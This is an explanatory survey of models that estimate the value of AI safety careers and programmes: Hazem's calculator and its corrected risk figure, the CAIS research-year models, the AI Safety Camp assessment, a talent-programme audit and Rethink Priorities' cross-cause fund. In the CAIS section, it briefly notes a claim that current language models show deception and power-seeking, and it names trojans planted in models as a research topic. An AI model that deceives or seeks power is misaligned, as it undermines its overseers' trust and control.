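Hazem is a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania who was choosing between doing AI safety research and founding companies to donate the proceeds. In April 2026 he published a spreadsheet that estimates the value of a safety career in GiveWell-equivalent dollars. He chose inputs that he considered sceptical because he wanted a minimum estimate that would persuade friends who doubted the idea.

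| Input | Default | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe | 0.75% | Attributed to the forecasting group Samotsvety |
| Cut in risk per doubling of research | 5% | A forum commenter's suggestion |
| Newcomer's research before AGI arrives | 1.7 quality-adjusted years | 3.6 calendar years, weighted by a study of Norwegian academics |
| Whole field's research | About 15,000 such years | The field's size |
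| Share nobody else would have done | 30% | His own judgment |
| People at stake | 90 billion | Present and future people, allowing for other extinction risks |
| Cost of saving a life | $4,000 | GiveWell's range of $3,000 to $5,500 |

The career is short because Hazem assumed that safety research stops mattering when AGI arrives, which he put at around 2033. The 1.7 years reflect the low output of junior researchers. In the Norwegian data, the less productive half of academics produced 15% of the work, or 0.3 times the average per person, and he applied that weight to a newcomer's first two years.

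With these inputs he valued the career at $13.6 million. He then discounted GiveWell donations to about 74% of their normal value, because a child saved from malaria gains little if AGI soon abolishes poverty or kills everyone. Matching the career would therefore take $18.4 million in donations, or $5.1 million for each of the 3.6 years.

The listed inputs don't quite reproduce that figure. The newcomer adds 1.7 years to 15,000, which is 0.00016 of a doubling, so the number of lives saved should be

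0.0075 × 0.05 × 0.00016 × 0.30 × 90 billion ≈ 1,650

At $4,000 each, these are worth $6.6 million, half of what Hazem reports, and the annual figure falls to about $2.5 million. A cut of 10% per doubling would give roughly his total, so the spreadsheet may use a different default from the text. He also writes that lowering the 5% to 3% reduces the annual figure to $1 million, but it should fall in proportion, to about $3 million.

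In May 2026, a member of Samotsvety pointed out a larger error. The group's published estimate of AI catastrophe was 25%, not 0.75%, and even its least worried forecaster had been above 0.75%. The January 2026 AGI forecast that Hazem cited did not exist either, since Samotsvety's last full forecast was from January 2023. Hazem could not say where the 0.75% had come from. He had used the language model Claude to find sources and had probably not checked the number. He put a correction above the article but left its text unchanged, warned that other figures were probably wrong too, and endorsed the article only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

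Using 25% instead of 0.75% raises the result 33-fold, from $5.1 million a year to about $170 million. The discount on donations hardly changes, because donations lose most of their value whether AGI goes well or badly. The Samotsvety member thought the other parameters looked about right and had independently reached a similar figure. The original 0.75% was so low that it made the estimate look more careful than it was, and readers who saw "very conservative inputs" had no reason to suspect a mistake.

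Even after correction, Hazem's estimate that a newcomer averts about 0.6 microdooms is well below the 16 in the microdoom post's logarithmic model. On the original inputs, his estimate is about 0.02, some 860 times lower than the post's. A factor of about 32 comes from the risk that each doubling removes, which is 0.04 percentage points for Hazem and 1.2 for the post. Another factor of 8 comes from the baseline, since he compares 1.7 years of junior work with all the research that the field will do before AGI, while the post compares one person with the current headcount. The rest comes from the 30% allowance for replaceability. Hazem offsets some of the difference by counting future people, which raises the value of each microdoom from 8,000 lives to 90,000.

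Hazem was least confident about the 5%, which started as an illustration in a comment on Taylor's post. He wrote that nobody had measured it, and that the whole field could remove 0.03 or 3 percentage points of risk depending on that assumption. The estimated reduction also depends on where the counting starts. Going from one research year to 15,000 takes nearly 14 doublings, which at 5% each would halve the risk, while going from 1,000 to 15,000 takes fewer than four, which would cut it by 18%.

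Other readers questioned the comparison with GiveWell. One noted that, on the calculator's assumptions, a donor could match $5 million given to global health by giving far less than $1 million a year to AI safety. The $5.1 million figure does not show whether someone who accepts those assumptions should do the research or pay someone else to do it. Hazem replied that he was addressing people who cared about global poverty and doubted the risks from AI.

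The most serious objections were that safety research might increase risk instead of reducing it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that the whole difficulty is making one's impact positive. He thinks work rarely ends up neutral, because nonsense draws attention away from better research and exaggerated results create false hope. Michael Dickens, another commenter, believes that much past safety research did harm by making AI easier to sell, which sped up its development. He was less sure that studies of today's models also do harm by crowding out work on more advanced systems.

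Neither gave figures, and Hazem had not considered the possibility. He suggested adding a probability that safety work increases the risk, as some models that compare causes do. Dickens thought it more important for a newcomer to have a theory of why earlier work had done harm and how to avoid repeating it. The objection undermines the claim that the calculator provides a floor. Every term in it is positive, so no inputs can make it show that a career does more harm than good. Sempere acknowledged the same gap in his model of the safety community. He counted only the positive side because he considered technical research relatively harmless, though he noted that people connected with the community had helped to create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

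### A rougher estimate from the same year

Another 2026 estimate, posted on LessWrong, took its author a couple of hours and measures the result in years of life saved. In the pessimistic case, 10,000 researchers work for 20 years and have a 1% chance of cutting the risk by 1%, with extinction due in 30 years. In the middle case, 2,500 researchers work for five years and have a 50% chance of cutting the risk by 5%, with extinction due in ten. One researcher's year of work saves about 40 years of life in the pessimistic case, or roughly one life, and about a million years in the middle case, or one life for every five minutes of work. At £2,500 per life, matching that year of work would take a donation of about £2,500 in the pessimistic case and £62.5 million in the middle case.

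Converted into microdooms, the middle case gives 10 per researcher, the same as the linear model, and the pessimistic case gives 0.01, close to Hazem's original inputs. The agreement is partly accidental. Both figures are averages, because the author divided the field's total effect by its size. A reader doubted that most safety researchers work on existential risk, since many focus on making products safe. The author invited anyone who thought only 200 researchers were doing useful work to adjust the figure, which would raise the value of each of the 200 and reduce everyone else's to zero.

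The model also leaves out the starting risk. It multiplies a 5% cut in risk directly by all the years of life at stake, which is correct only if extinction is otherwise certain. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad points out that treating a relative reduction as an absolute one overstates the benefit by a factor of 1/*r*, where *r* is the starting risk. If the starting risk is 20%, the middle case is five times too high, and its 10 microdooms become 2. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, it is about 260 times too high, and a year of research saves roughly 100 lives instead of 25,000.

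## Models that count research years

The weakest inputs in the risk models are the guesses about how much research lowers the risk, such as Hazem's 5% per doubling. In July 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, published models that avoid such guesses. CAIS had commissioned them to compare programmes that bring people into AI safety. The models measure a programme by the research its participants will go on to do, counted in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs).

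The modellers accepted that basis points would make a programme easier to compare with others. But a basis-point estimate needs strong assumptions about how research turns into safety, whereas an organiser can find out how many people a programme reached and what they now work on. Because QARYs count only research, these models give no value to work by politicians, lobbyists and military leaders. An organiser can therefore use them to rank two workshops, but not to compare a workshop with a campaign for better laws.

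### What one research year contains

One QARY is 2,000 hours of work done today by a research scientist of average ability for the machine learning field, at the peak of their productivity. The topic has to be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of inputs designed to fool a model. All other work counts for more or less than this, according to six weights:

| Weight | What it measures | Values in the models |
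|---|---|---|
| Researcher type | Worth of an hour's work compared with a research scientist's hour | Scientist 1, professor 10, engineer 0.1, PhD student 0.1 |
| Ability | Worth of an hour's work compared with that of an average machine learning researcher | About 1 for most participants, 10 for an exceptional scientist |
| Relevance | Worth of an hour on this topic compared with an hour on adversarial robustness | 0 for topics of little use to safety, up to 100 |
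| Productivity | Output compared with the person's own peak | About 0.5 halfway through a PhD |
| Time discount | Worth of research done later compared with research done now | 0.8 after one year |
| Staying | Chance that the person still works in AI | Falls over a career |

The model multiplies the weights and adds up the result over 60 years:

QARYs per participant = type × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ (labour × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying) dt

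It does this for a world with the programme and for a world without it. The modellers take the difference as the benefit and divide it by the cost in millions of dollars.

*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) begins with a hypothetical programme that spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and would then work for 58 years. The programme moves them to adversarial robustness from a topic with a relevance of 0, and every other weight is 1. It therefore produces 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs per student and 11.6 in total, or 58 QARYs per $1 million.

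The modellers apply the same steps to a real programme that spends $50,000 on stipends for undergraduates doing safety research. On the simple assumptions it produces 28 QARYs, which implies about 24 students at roughly $2,000 each. The modellers then adjust for the students' chances of entering good PhD programmes and finding research jobs, counting each one who becomes a professor as ten scientists, and the total rises to 130. Adjusting for ability and relevance raises it to 900, mainly because the stipends steer students towards topics that CAIS rates highly. Adjusting for productivity, leaving the field and the time discount then cuts it to 17, since most of the research lies many years ahead. That is 340 QARYs per $1 million.

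Here are the programmes in order of cost-effectiveness. Two baselines show what CAIS would get by paying a researcher directly to study trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted in a model. NeurIPS is a large machine learning conference.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, ten days for secondary school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course on machine learning safety | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
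| Baseline: PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Baseline: research scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Undergraduate stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize contest | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| NeurIPS safety workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Hypothetical cheaper workshop | $35,000 | 250 | 7,000 |
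| Hypothetical prize on a more relevant topic | $50,000 | 490 | 9,900 |
| NeurIPS safety social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

Atlas comes last partly because it cost so much per student and its students were so young. It also taught general reasoning skills, which the model does not count. Its organisers were too busy to discuss the inputs, so the modellers tended to choose optimistic values where they were unsure.

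### Why a $5,200 social came first

The social's score is about 6,000 times that of Atlas, and a few inputs reproduce it. About 310 people attended. Many were professors, so the model treats them as 680 scientists. It assumes that the event raised the average relevance of their research from 0.206 to 0.2574 for the rest of their careers. Over 60 years that comes to

680 × (0.2574 − 0.206) × 60 ≈ 2,100 QARYs

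Adjusting for productivity, people leaving and time divides this by about 14, which gives 150. The social event cost around $15 per person, so even this tiny shift in each person's work is very cheap compared with the baseline scientist, who costs $500,000.

The attendance figure is a rough estimate of how many people stayed for more than five minutes. A commenter who ran the code was surprised that such an event could be worth half a research year per person, and traced the result to a line that adds 0.2 × 3 to 0.2 × 100 and divides the sum by 400 attendees. The commenter took it to mean that 103 people each gained 0.2. But the modellers said they had multiplied the chance that participants pursue each topic by the topic's relevance, which suggests that, among 400 attendees, an expected 0.2 people take up a topic with a relevance of 3 and another 0.2 take up one with a relevance of 100.

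If so, 97% of the social's value comes from a one-in-five chance that it moved a single person into top-rated work. If that chance were about one in 60, the social would only match the NeurIPS workshop. Nobody at CAIS could have told these two chances apart by watching the event. The commenter also noticed that the code divides by 400 attendees but simulates about 312, which changes the result by less than a third.

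The modellers recommended that CAIS run several kinds of programme at once if the budget is large, rather than only socials, because a social can't absorb much more money.

The estimates depend heavily on the relevance weights, which CAIS staff chose. The hypothetical prize differs from the Trojan Detection Challenge only in having $15,000 less prize money and a topic with a relevance of 100 instead of 10, but it scores 25 times as high. The modellers acknowledged that two plausible views of relevance could change a programme's estimated impact by three orders of magnitude.

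### How the discount rate reorders the list

CAIS treats research done next year as 20% less valuable than research done today. A third-year undergraduate needs about eight years to finish a PhD, and 0.8⁸ is 0.17, so a year of research at that point is worth 0.17 of a year now. Someone who thinks research becomes 20% more valuable each year would instead value it at 1.2⁸, or 4.3, current years. Even if they agreed with CAIS on every fact about a student, they would value the student's first year after the PhD 26 times as much.

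The modellers based the 20% on how research fields grow. New topics in machine learning often grow exponentially at first, so a topic that starts a year earlier might have 20% more researchers today. The modellers thought even 30% was plausible, especially if advanced AI arrives soon. In response to the possible objection that the most useful safety work needs models and concepts that don't exist yet, they argued that current language models already show some deception and power-seeking, and that evaluation methods should still work if the way AI is built changes.

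The time-related adjustments, of which the discount is the largest, affect young participants most. They reduce the scores of the professional events by a factor of about 14, the student group by 20, the stipends and the summer course by 50, and Atlas by 70. Among the student programmes, the student group ranks first at very high discount rates, because it includes PhD students who are already doing research, and joint last at very low ones. As the discount rate rises, professional events score better relative to student programmes, but the order among the professional events never changes.

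At the lowest rates the modellers plotted, some of them negative, the undergraduate stipends score highest. That result requires a strong preference for later research, because the social scores about 22 times as high as the stipends before any time-related adjustments.

Hazem's calculator assumes AGI arrives around 2033 and counts no research done after that, which gives students' work less value than any steady discount rate would. A student who was eight years from finishing a PhD in 2026 would finish in 2034, so the calculator would count none of their research after the PhD.

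### What readers questioned

One reader asked how funding a single scientist could be worth "87" years of research. The published figure is 84, and the reply explained most of it. The baseline assumes a scientist ten times as able as the average, working on a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, which makes 100. Discounting within the year brings this down to about 90, and productivity slightly below the peak accounts for the rest. For the PhD student, the rough sum was

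100 × 0.5 (productivity) × 0.1 (type) × 5 (years) × 0.5 (discount) = 12.5

and more exact inputs bring it close to the 8.7 in the table.

Someone reading the code later reported that every ability setting was equal to 1, and asked where the 10 came from. The published figure of 84 requires the 10, so either the code sets it somewhere else or the table came from another version. Setting ability to 1 throughout would barely change the results for the student programmes, since their participants are already rated close to average, apart from the group's PhD students at 1.5. But the scientist baseline would fall to about 17 QARYs per $1 million, below the summer course. The claim that stipends beat direct funding by two to one therefore depends on CAIS being able to find a scientist ten times better than most and hire them for $500,000.

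Another reader asked how the modellers estimated the shift in participants' research. The modellers had asked people who had run the programmes what participants worked on before and after, then applied CAIS's relevance weights. They called this method far from perfect and hoped to survey participants in future. The reader thought the results were of little use to outsiders, except to show what CAIS staff believed.

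The modellers replied that the shifts differed by only about a factor of two between the professional programmes, while cost per participant differed by a factor of about 20. This is a fair defence of the ranking if the shifts are right, but they are guesses too. The modellers also varied other inputs for the student programmes and found the results "surprisingly stable". But one of those tests changed the students' job prospects by only a third, which could hardly have changed a ranking in which the top programme scores 70 times as high as the bottom one.

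### The price of a new researcher at AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into project teams with a research mentor for several weeks. Arb Research, a consultancy, assessed the camp at the organisers' request around the start of 2024. Arb disclosed that its directors, Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, are alumni of the camp.

Sam Holton led the assessment, and his team looked up the publications of 101 participants from three camps. Of these, 21 had first published on AI safety after the camp, not counting their camp project. Eight of the 21 had no earlier research experience in AI or related fields, and Holton counted these eight, or 7.9% of the 101, as people whose careers the camp had plausibly changed. In a survey, four of the 24 people who replied (17%) called the camp pivotal. That rate falls to 1.6% if the camp was pivotal for none of the people who didn't reply.

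Holton estimated that 5% to 10% of camp participants become new researchers. At $60,000 to $300,000 per 100 participants, each new researcher costs $6,000 to $60,000, with middle estimates of $12,000 and $30,000. Even the highest figure is below the $125,000 value that Alexander's respondents gave a typical MATS graduate, although a camp participant has had less training.

In the comments, Holton converted his result into QARYs. He assumed that a new researcher does ten adjusted years of work, which at $30,000 per researcher gives 333 QARYs per $1 million. A commenter objected that ten is impossible at a 20% discount rate, because even an endless career of average research starting today adds up to only five discounted years. CAIS also counts an engineer as a tenth of a scientist. Holton then reduced the ten years to 4.5 and assumed that half of the new researchers become scientists and the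 rest count for nothing, which gave about 75 QARYs per $1 million. A three-year delay before they enter the field would halve that to about 38, which is close to the table's figure for funding a PhD student and about a ninth of his first answer.

Arb's work uses better evidence than the CAIS models because it began with a record of what people did, but Arb still had to guess what they would have done otherwise. One alumnus wrote in the comments that he had moved into alignment through the camp, taken an online course at the same time and then attended MATS twice, so all three programmes could claim full credit for him.

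### What programmes publish about themselves

The CAIS models need follow-up data on what participants do after a programme and what similar people do without it. Programmes now publish a good deal about what their participants go on to do. Khire, yix and colleagues, in *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026*, report that more than 15 members of their student group found AI safety roles that year, which they call an outlier. Hazell (2025), in *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives*, wrote after two years at Open Philanthropy that the return on such programmes had surprised him when he examined the numbers.

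*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) audited 17 programmes, including MATS, BlueDot Impact and AI Safety Camp. Thomas-Walters is a professional evaluator with no stake in any of them. None of the 17 had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other control group, and none had fixed its measures of success before a cohort began. Two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and one gave a full cost per outcome. She estimated that at least $70 million had gone into such programmes.

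The claims varied in quality. LASR Labs said in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni had gone on to work in AI safety or security. BlueDot Impact, which has raised $35 million, reported that 25% of its graduates find impactful roles within six months, but didn't define "impactful" or say how many graduates it had. AI Safety Camp, which had a much smaller budget, was the only program to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full. Ryan Kidd of MATS pointed out that the camp did so because it was struggling to raise money.

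MATS publishes more than most. In its *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024), 78% of respondents said a publication of theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. But only 46% of alumni replied, and 30% of respondents said they would have taken part without a stipend, so they might well have entered the field anyway. The analysis also names three alumni working on AI capabilities, two of them training new models at Anthropic. A QARY model would typically give that work a relevance of zero, while someone who thinks faster AI progress is dangerous would want a negative weight. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of 123 survey replies from 2025, cautions that they skew heavily towards engaged and successful alumni.

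Thomas-Walters proposed a remedy that takes little work. Programmes score their applicants and admit those above a cut-off. People just above and just below it should be about equally good, so a jump in outcomes at the cut-off estimates the programme's effect. Her main outcome would be full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the decision, which researchers can often check online. The scores already exist, and there are many rejected applicants. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

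Small cohorts are the main difficulty, as she acknowledged. If half of the rejected applicants enter the field anyway, a comparison of 120 fellows, about one MATS cohort, with 120 near-misses could reliably detect only a difference of about 18 percentage points or more, by the usual statistical standards. With 15 fellows, the size of a LASR cohort, the difference would have to exceed 40 points. A proper cut-off analysis needs even more people, so she suggested pooling the programmes.

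Several readers objected that a few participants produce most of a programme's value, and that a study of borderline applicants would miss them. ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, expects the best three of 15 participants to achieve more than the other 12 combined. Thomas-Walters answered that the best participants are also the most likely to have succeeded without help. She conceded that her method would be more useful to a funder for deciding whether to admit 70 people instead of 60 than for deciding whether a programme should exist. ML4Good published its own assessment after reading the audit, with a response rate and a full cost per outcome, and plans to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

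Neither the QARY models nor Arb's assessment accounts for the possibility that a similar candidate would have taken a graduate's job if the graduate had not. Thomas-Walters suggested asking hiring managers, when they hire someone, what they would have done if that person had not applied.

Kidd's defence was that MATS exists mainly to get talented people into the field sooner, whether or not they would have arrived anyway. The QARY framework can estimate the value of that speedup. At a 20% discount rate, bringing a whole career forward by a year makes it worth 25% more, and six months makes it worth 12% more. In the 2024 survey, 10% of alumni said MATS had sped up a publication by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months. If careers moved forward by similar amounts, the gain from speed would be a small fraction of what a programme could claim for creating a researcher.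 Thomas-Walters noted that the time an applicant takes to find a first role is easy to observe, so programmes could measure this gain by comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place.

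## Models that compare AI safety with other causes

A donor can use QARYs to rank two training programmes, but not to choose between alignment research and malaria nets. Hazem's calculator compared a safety career with global health donations, but it had no input for the chance that safety work does harm. In 2023 Rethink Priorities released a cross-cause cost-effectiveness model that could make such comparisons and had an input for harm.

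### One unit for every cause

The model covers projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk, and gives every result in DALYs averted per $1,000. A DALY, or disability-adjusted life year, is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. The model converts animal suffering into this unit by discounting for the chance that a species is sentient and for its capacity for welfare. It credits work on existential risk with the years of human life that would otherwise be lost.

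Users enter a range for each uncertain input. The program draws a random value from each range, calculates a result, and repeats this many times (150,000 in the first version). This method, called Monte Carlo simulation, shows how widely the results vary as well as their average.

In each run, the program also determines at random whether the project works. If a project has a 30% chance of failing, Rethink Priorities' model records a zero in about 30% of runs, whereas a simpler model would cut every result by 30%. Both methods give the same average, but recording the zeros shows a donor how often the money would achieve nothing.

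### How an AI misalignment project enters

For an AI project, each run goes through these steps:

1. It draws whether the project has any effect on the risk.
2. If it does, the run draws whether the project helps or harms.
3. It draws the size of the change in yearly risk, which lasts for a few decades at most.
4. It draws whether an extinction event happens, and counts the years of life that the project saved or destroyed.

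The tool's defaults for a small AI misalignment project were a 96.4% chance of no effect and, if there was an effect, a 70% chance that it was good. The project therefore had about a 2.5% chance of helping (0.036 × 0.7) and about a 1.1% chance of harming (0.036 × 0.3). In the tool, a successful project lowered the risk by 0.000001 to 0.000055, or 1 to 55 microdooms, and a harmful one raised it by 30% as much.

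If that range is the size of a success, and a typical success averts 10 microdooms, the average works out like this:

| Outcome | Chance | Microdooms averted | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 96.4% | 0 | 0 |
| Helps | 2.52% | 10 | 0.252 |
| Harms | 1.08% | −3 | −0.032 |
| Average | | | 0.22 |

The possibility of harm therefore reduces the average benefit by only 13%. The average would become negative if the harm were more than 2.3 times as large as the benefit, or if the chance of helping fell from 70% to below 23%. Someone who agrees with Dickens that much past safety research did harm could enter such figures and get a negative average.

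The large project, a "megaproject" with a budget of $8 billion to $28 billion, had a 97.3% chance of no effect and the same 70/30 split. A reader asked why billions of dollars should be more likely to achieve nothing than a small grant. The developers agreed that this looked wrong and said they would probably update it. Another reader thought the chance of success was far too low for so much money. A developer replied that money may be unable to solve alignment if the problem is very hard, and isn't needed if the problem is easy. Even if the difficulty lies in between, someone still has to persuade AI companies and governments to adopt the solution. This is a good argument against a high chance of success, but it doesn't explain why the chance should be 2.7%.

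The developers asked users not to put much weight on any of the defaults, because they had focused on building a general tool and had not tried to refine their assumptions or even agree on them.

### Why a few runs decide the average

A forum user who tried the defaults soon after the release noted these results:

| Project | Average DALYs averted per $1,000 | Range after weighting for risk aversion |
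|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 1.7 | 1 to 2 |
| GiveWell's funding threshold | 21 | 16 to 21 |
| Safety of nanotechnology | 73 | −10 to 73 |
| Reducing biological risks | 132 | 0 to 132 |
| AI misalignment megaproject | 154 | −56 to 154 |
| Campaigns for chickens | 719 | 221 to 717 |

The megaproject looks seven times as good as GiveWell's threshold, but it made no difference in more than 99.6% of runs. Even when the project affects the risk, in most runs either no extinction event occurs or the project fails to prevent it. The most extreme 0.1% of runs, about 150 out of 150,000, supplied more than four-fifths of the value. Without them, the average fell from 154 to 27, and without the most extreme 1% it was zero.

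The problem is much worse for a small project. If a success averts 10 microdooms, the project prevents extinction in 0.0252 × 0.00001 of all runs, or about one in 4 million. A batch of 150,000 runs has about a 4% chance of containing at least one such case. Estimating the average to within roughly 10% takes about a hundred cases, or about 400 million runs, even if every future is equally valuable.

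Futures in the model differ enormously, however. By default it stops counting after 1,000 years, with the population limited by what the Earth can support, but users can extend this. People then spread to other star systems at a constant speed *v* in every direction, so the volume they occupy grows with the cube of time. Adding up the years of life until extinction at time *T* gives

years of life ∝ *v*³ × *T*⁴

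Doubling the speed at which people spread multiplies the value of survival by 8, and doubling the time to extinction multiplies it by 16, while making each life twice as good only doubles it. A one-in-a-thousand chance that people spread 100 times faster than expected would add 0.001 × 100³, or 1,000 times the value of the expected case. Nobody knows the speed or the time to extinction, so the average depends on how wide a range the user allows for each. Rethink Priorities found that existential risk projects beat all others on average over a long future, but that the estimate kept switching between positive and negative until the program had drawn billions of samples.

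More samples reduce random error, but they can't correct a wrong range or a missing connection between inputs. The program draws each input independently. Rethink Priorities warned that if projects were more likely to backfire in futures where humanity expands quickly, the average could become massively negative. With the default inputs for the small project, the benefit is 7.8 times as large as the harm, so if people spread twice as fast in the futures where the project backfires, the harm would increase eightfold and cancel the whole benefit.

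### What risk aversion does to the estimate

A donor who maximises expected value will accept a 99.6% chance of achieving nothing if the possible benefit is large enough. Many donors would not. Rethink Priorities distinguishes three kinds of risk aversion. Some people most want to avoid the worst states of the world, others dislike the chance that their own gift does nothing or does harm, and others distrust bets with unknown probabilities.

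The first attitude could favour AI safety work, because extinction is one of the worst outcomes and the donor wants it to be less likely, whoever gets the credit. The second counts against it. If a donor gives harm more weight than an equal amount of good, the estimate on the defaults above falls to zero when that weight reaches 7.8. A donor who ignores very unlikely successes also loses nearly all the benefit, since it comes from a fraction of a percent of the runs. The tool's weightings were more elaborate, and they moved the megaproject's estimate from 154 to as low as −56. A forum user reported that nearly all the alternative weightings gave negative values for an AI megaproject, and concluded that finding out whether a project helps or harms matters more than the exact averages.

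The negative results show that two donors who accept the same facts can reasonably disagree about whether to fund AI safety work. They don't show that the work is harmful, because they assume, as a placeholder, a 30% chance that it backfires.

### Dickens's model of alignment and animals

The 2023 model counts years of human life, so it captures the value of preventing extinction but not of making the future better for whoever lives in it. *Cost-effectiveness model for AI alignment-to-animals vs. alignment-in-general* (Dickens, 2026) compares these two aims. It defines general alignment as getting a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people, to pursue any chosen goal without killing everyone. Alignment to animals means ensuring that this goal takes animal welfare into account. Alignment to animals only matters if somebody solves general alignment and if an AI aligned with people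 would not treat animals well anyway.

Dickens assumed that solving general alignment would cost between $1 billion and $1 trillion, with a 75% chance that the cost is above $32 billion. He used a second range for how much the world will spend, and the two ranges together gave a 12% chance that spending will exceed the cost. If the cost is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale within the parts of its range below and above $32 billion, fixed total spending of about $5 billion would give the same 12%. Dickens would have guessed nearer 20%, but he did not change the inputs.

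He had no data for the other main inputs. From intuition, he estimated that alignment to animals would be 3 to 30 times cheaper than general alignment. He also guessed that each dollar spent now on alignment to animals, the neglected problem, would have 1 to 10 times its direct effect by attracting more people, and he applied no such multiplier to general alignment. He estimated a 70% chance that an aligned AI would be good for animals by default.

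The average of a lognormal range from 3 to 30 is about 12, and that of 1 to 10 is about 4. Multiplying these by the two probabilities nearly reproduces his first result:

12.1 × 4.0 × 0.12 × 0.30 ≈ 1.7

A dollar therefore makes 1.7 times as much progress on alignment to animals as on general alignment, with a 90% interval of 0.22 to 5.1. This compares progress on two problems that may not be equally important, so Dickens also compared their effects on animals alone. General alignment already helps animals in the 70% of cases where aligned AI is good for them. In the other 30%, he assumed that the outcome is bad by only 0.01 to 0.1 times as much as the good outcome is good. An average of 0.04 gives

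1.7 × (1 + 0.04) ÷ (0.70 − 0.30 × 0.04) ≈ 2.6

which is close to the 2.7 that his model produced, with a 90% interval of 0.34 to 7.9.

Removing the bonus for attracting people divides the result by four, which makes general alignment 1.5 times as good for animals. The assumption about how bad the bad outcomes are matters even more. Dickens thought somebody could reasonably assume they are 100 times as bad as the good outcome is good, for example if people spread wild animal suffering through the universe. But the ratio's denominator reaches zero when they are 2.3 times as bad, and above that, solving general alignment alone would make things worse for animals on average. The ratio then stops being meaningful, and the two kinds of work are no longer close substitutes.

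Dickens listed further weaknesses in the model. It measures average progress by giving every dollar equal credit, because the mathematics became awkward when he tried to calculate the chance that one more dollar would decide the outcome. It also treats misaligned AI as neutral for animals and ignores the possibility that some alignment methods are better for animals than others. The result matched what he would have guessed beforehand, and he admitted that he might have unconsciously adjusted the inputs to produce it.

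He took the model as weak evidence that alignment to animals isn't dramatically better than general alignment. He already preferred advocating a pause in AI development to more alignment research, so he now thought pause advocacy was better than alignment to animals too. That step relies on a comparison he had not modelled.

### From a calculator to a fund

Neither model allocated money by itself. In May 2026 Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which divides donations among other funds according to a new model. At launch it covered eight funds: two for global health, three for animals, and one each for nuclear weapons policy, biosecurity and AI. The AI fund is the Frontier AI Fund, run by the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy. The model values that fund's likely grants as a group, so it can't rank individual alignment projects.

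For each fund, the modellers estimate what an additional dollar achieves and how quickly this falls as the fund grows. They measure the benefits of the catastrophic risk funds in expected years of life saved. At launch, they broke down every fund's results by six time periods, from the next five years to more than 500 years ahead, and by eight attitudes to risk.

The model then applies moral assumptions through "worldviews", which are sets of positions on the value of animals, the importance of the far future and the treatment of risk. Rethink Priorities divides its confidence among them, and the launch version had 14. To score a fund under a worldview, the model multiplies the fund's impact in each period by the worldview's weight for that period and adds up the results.

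An invented example shows how much the AI fund's score depends on the far future. Suppose a dollar for AI safety produces 1 unit of good within a century and 1,000 units later, while a dollar for health produces 20 units, all within a century. If the far future has a weight of *w*, the AI fund scores 1 + 1,000*w* and the health fund scores 20. The health fund therefore scores 20 times as high when *w* is zero, but the AI fund scores higher once *w* exceeds 1.9%. Five of the 14 worldviews, with 30% of the total confidence, gave no weight to anything more than a century away.

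The method for combining worldviews then limits how far one of them can dominate. Suppose a worldview with 10% of the confidence gives the AI fund a score of 1,000, while the others give it 0 and their own favourite 20. Weighting the scores by confidence and adding them gives the AI fund 100 points and the favourite 18, so the AI fund receives all the money until its returns fall. Nash bargaining instead treats worldviews as delegates dividing a budget. In the simplest case, the 10% worldview is allotted 10% of the money, whether its score is 1,000 or a trillion. Rethink Priorities averages several methods and favours bargaining, so the vast futures that decided the 2023 results have much less influence here.

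At launch, the modellers allocated 46% of a hypothetical $200 million to animal welfare. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* attributes the large share to the number of animals that may suffer, the low cost of helping each one, and effects that are easier to observe than those of work on catastrophic risks.

### How the fund treats AI

In the model, advanced AI is both a danger that one fund tries to reduce and something that could make the other funds' work pointless. The launch version cut the scores of every fund outside AI by 40%, including those for biosecurity and nuclear weapons. Marcus Davis of Rethink Priorities wrote in the comments on the launch post that he had set the figure using his own judgment, after informally asking several people who work on AI or compare causes, some of them at AI companies. He called it an approximation and hoped to replace it with a formal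 survey.

A commenter doubted that 46% for animals made sense if AI might soon transform the world. Davis replied that raising the discount to 90% would give little more to AI safety, and less to catastrophic risks overall. One possible reason is that, in the invented example, a 90% discount lowers the health fund's score from 20 to 2, which still beats the AI fund's 1 in any worldview that ignores the far future. The discount changes the winner only in worldviews that give the far future a very small weight above zero. Davis also cited attitudes to risk, since making other funds worse does not make a cautious worldview more willing to fund a project that is unlikely to succeed.

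Rethink Priorities has since changed the method. Its *Methodology* gives each fund its own multiplier for the effects of AI, which can be above 1 if AI would make the work more effective, and accounts separately for the chance that extinction cuts the work short. Some worldviews also give less weight to extreme estimates, for example by shrinking results above the 97.5th percentile. In the 2023 defaults, the AI megaproject's entire benefit lay above that percentile.

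The modellers say that the division of extinction risk between AI, biology and nuclear weapons is uncertain, and small changes to it can move much of the money. They are less confident in the split between the funds for these three risks than in the rest of the allocation. They also assume that the present is an unusually dangerous period that humanity may get past. Thorstad used arithmetic to challenge this assumption, and the modellers concede that the risk might never fall.

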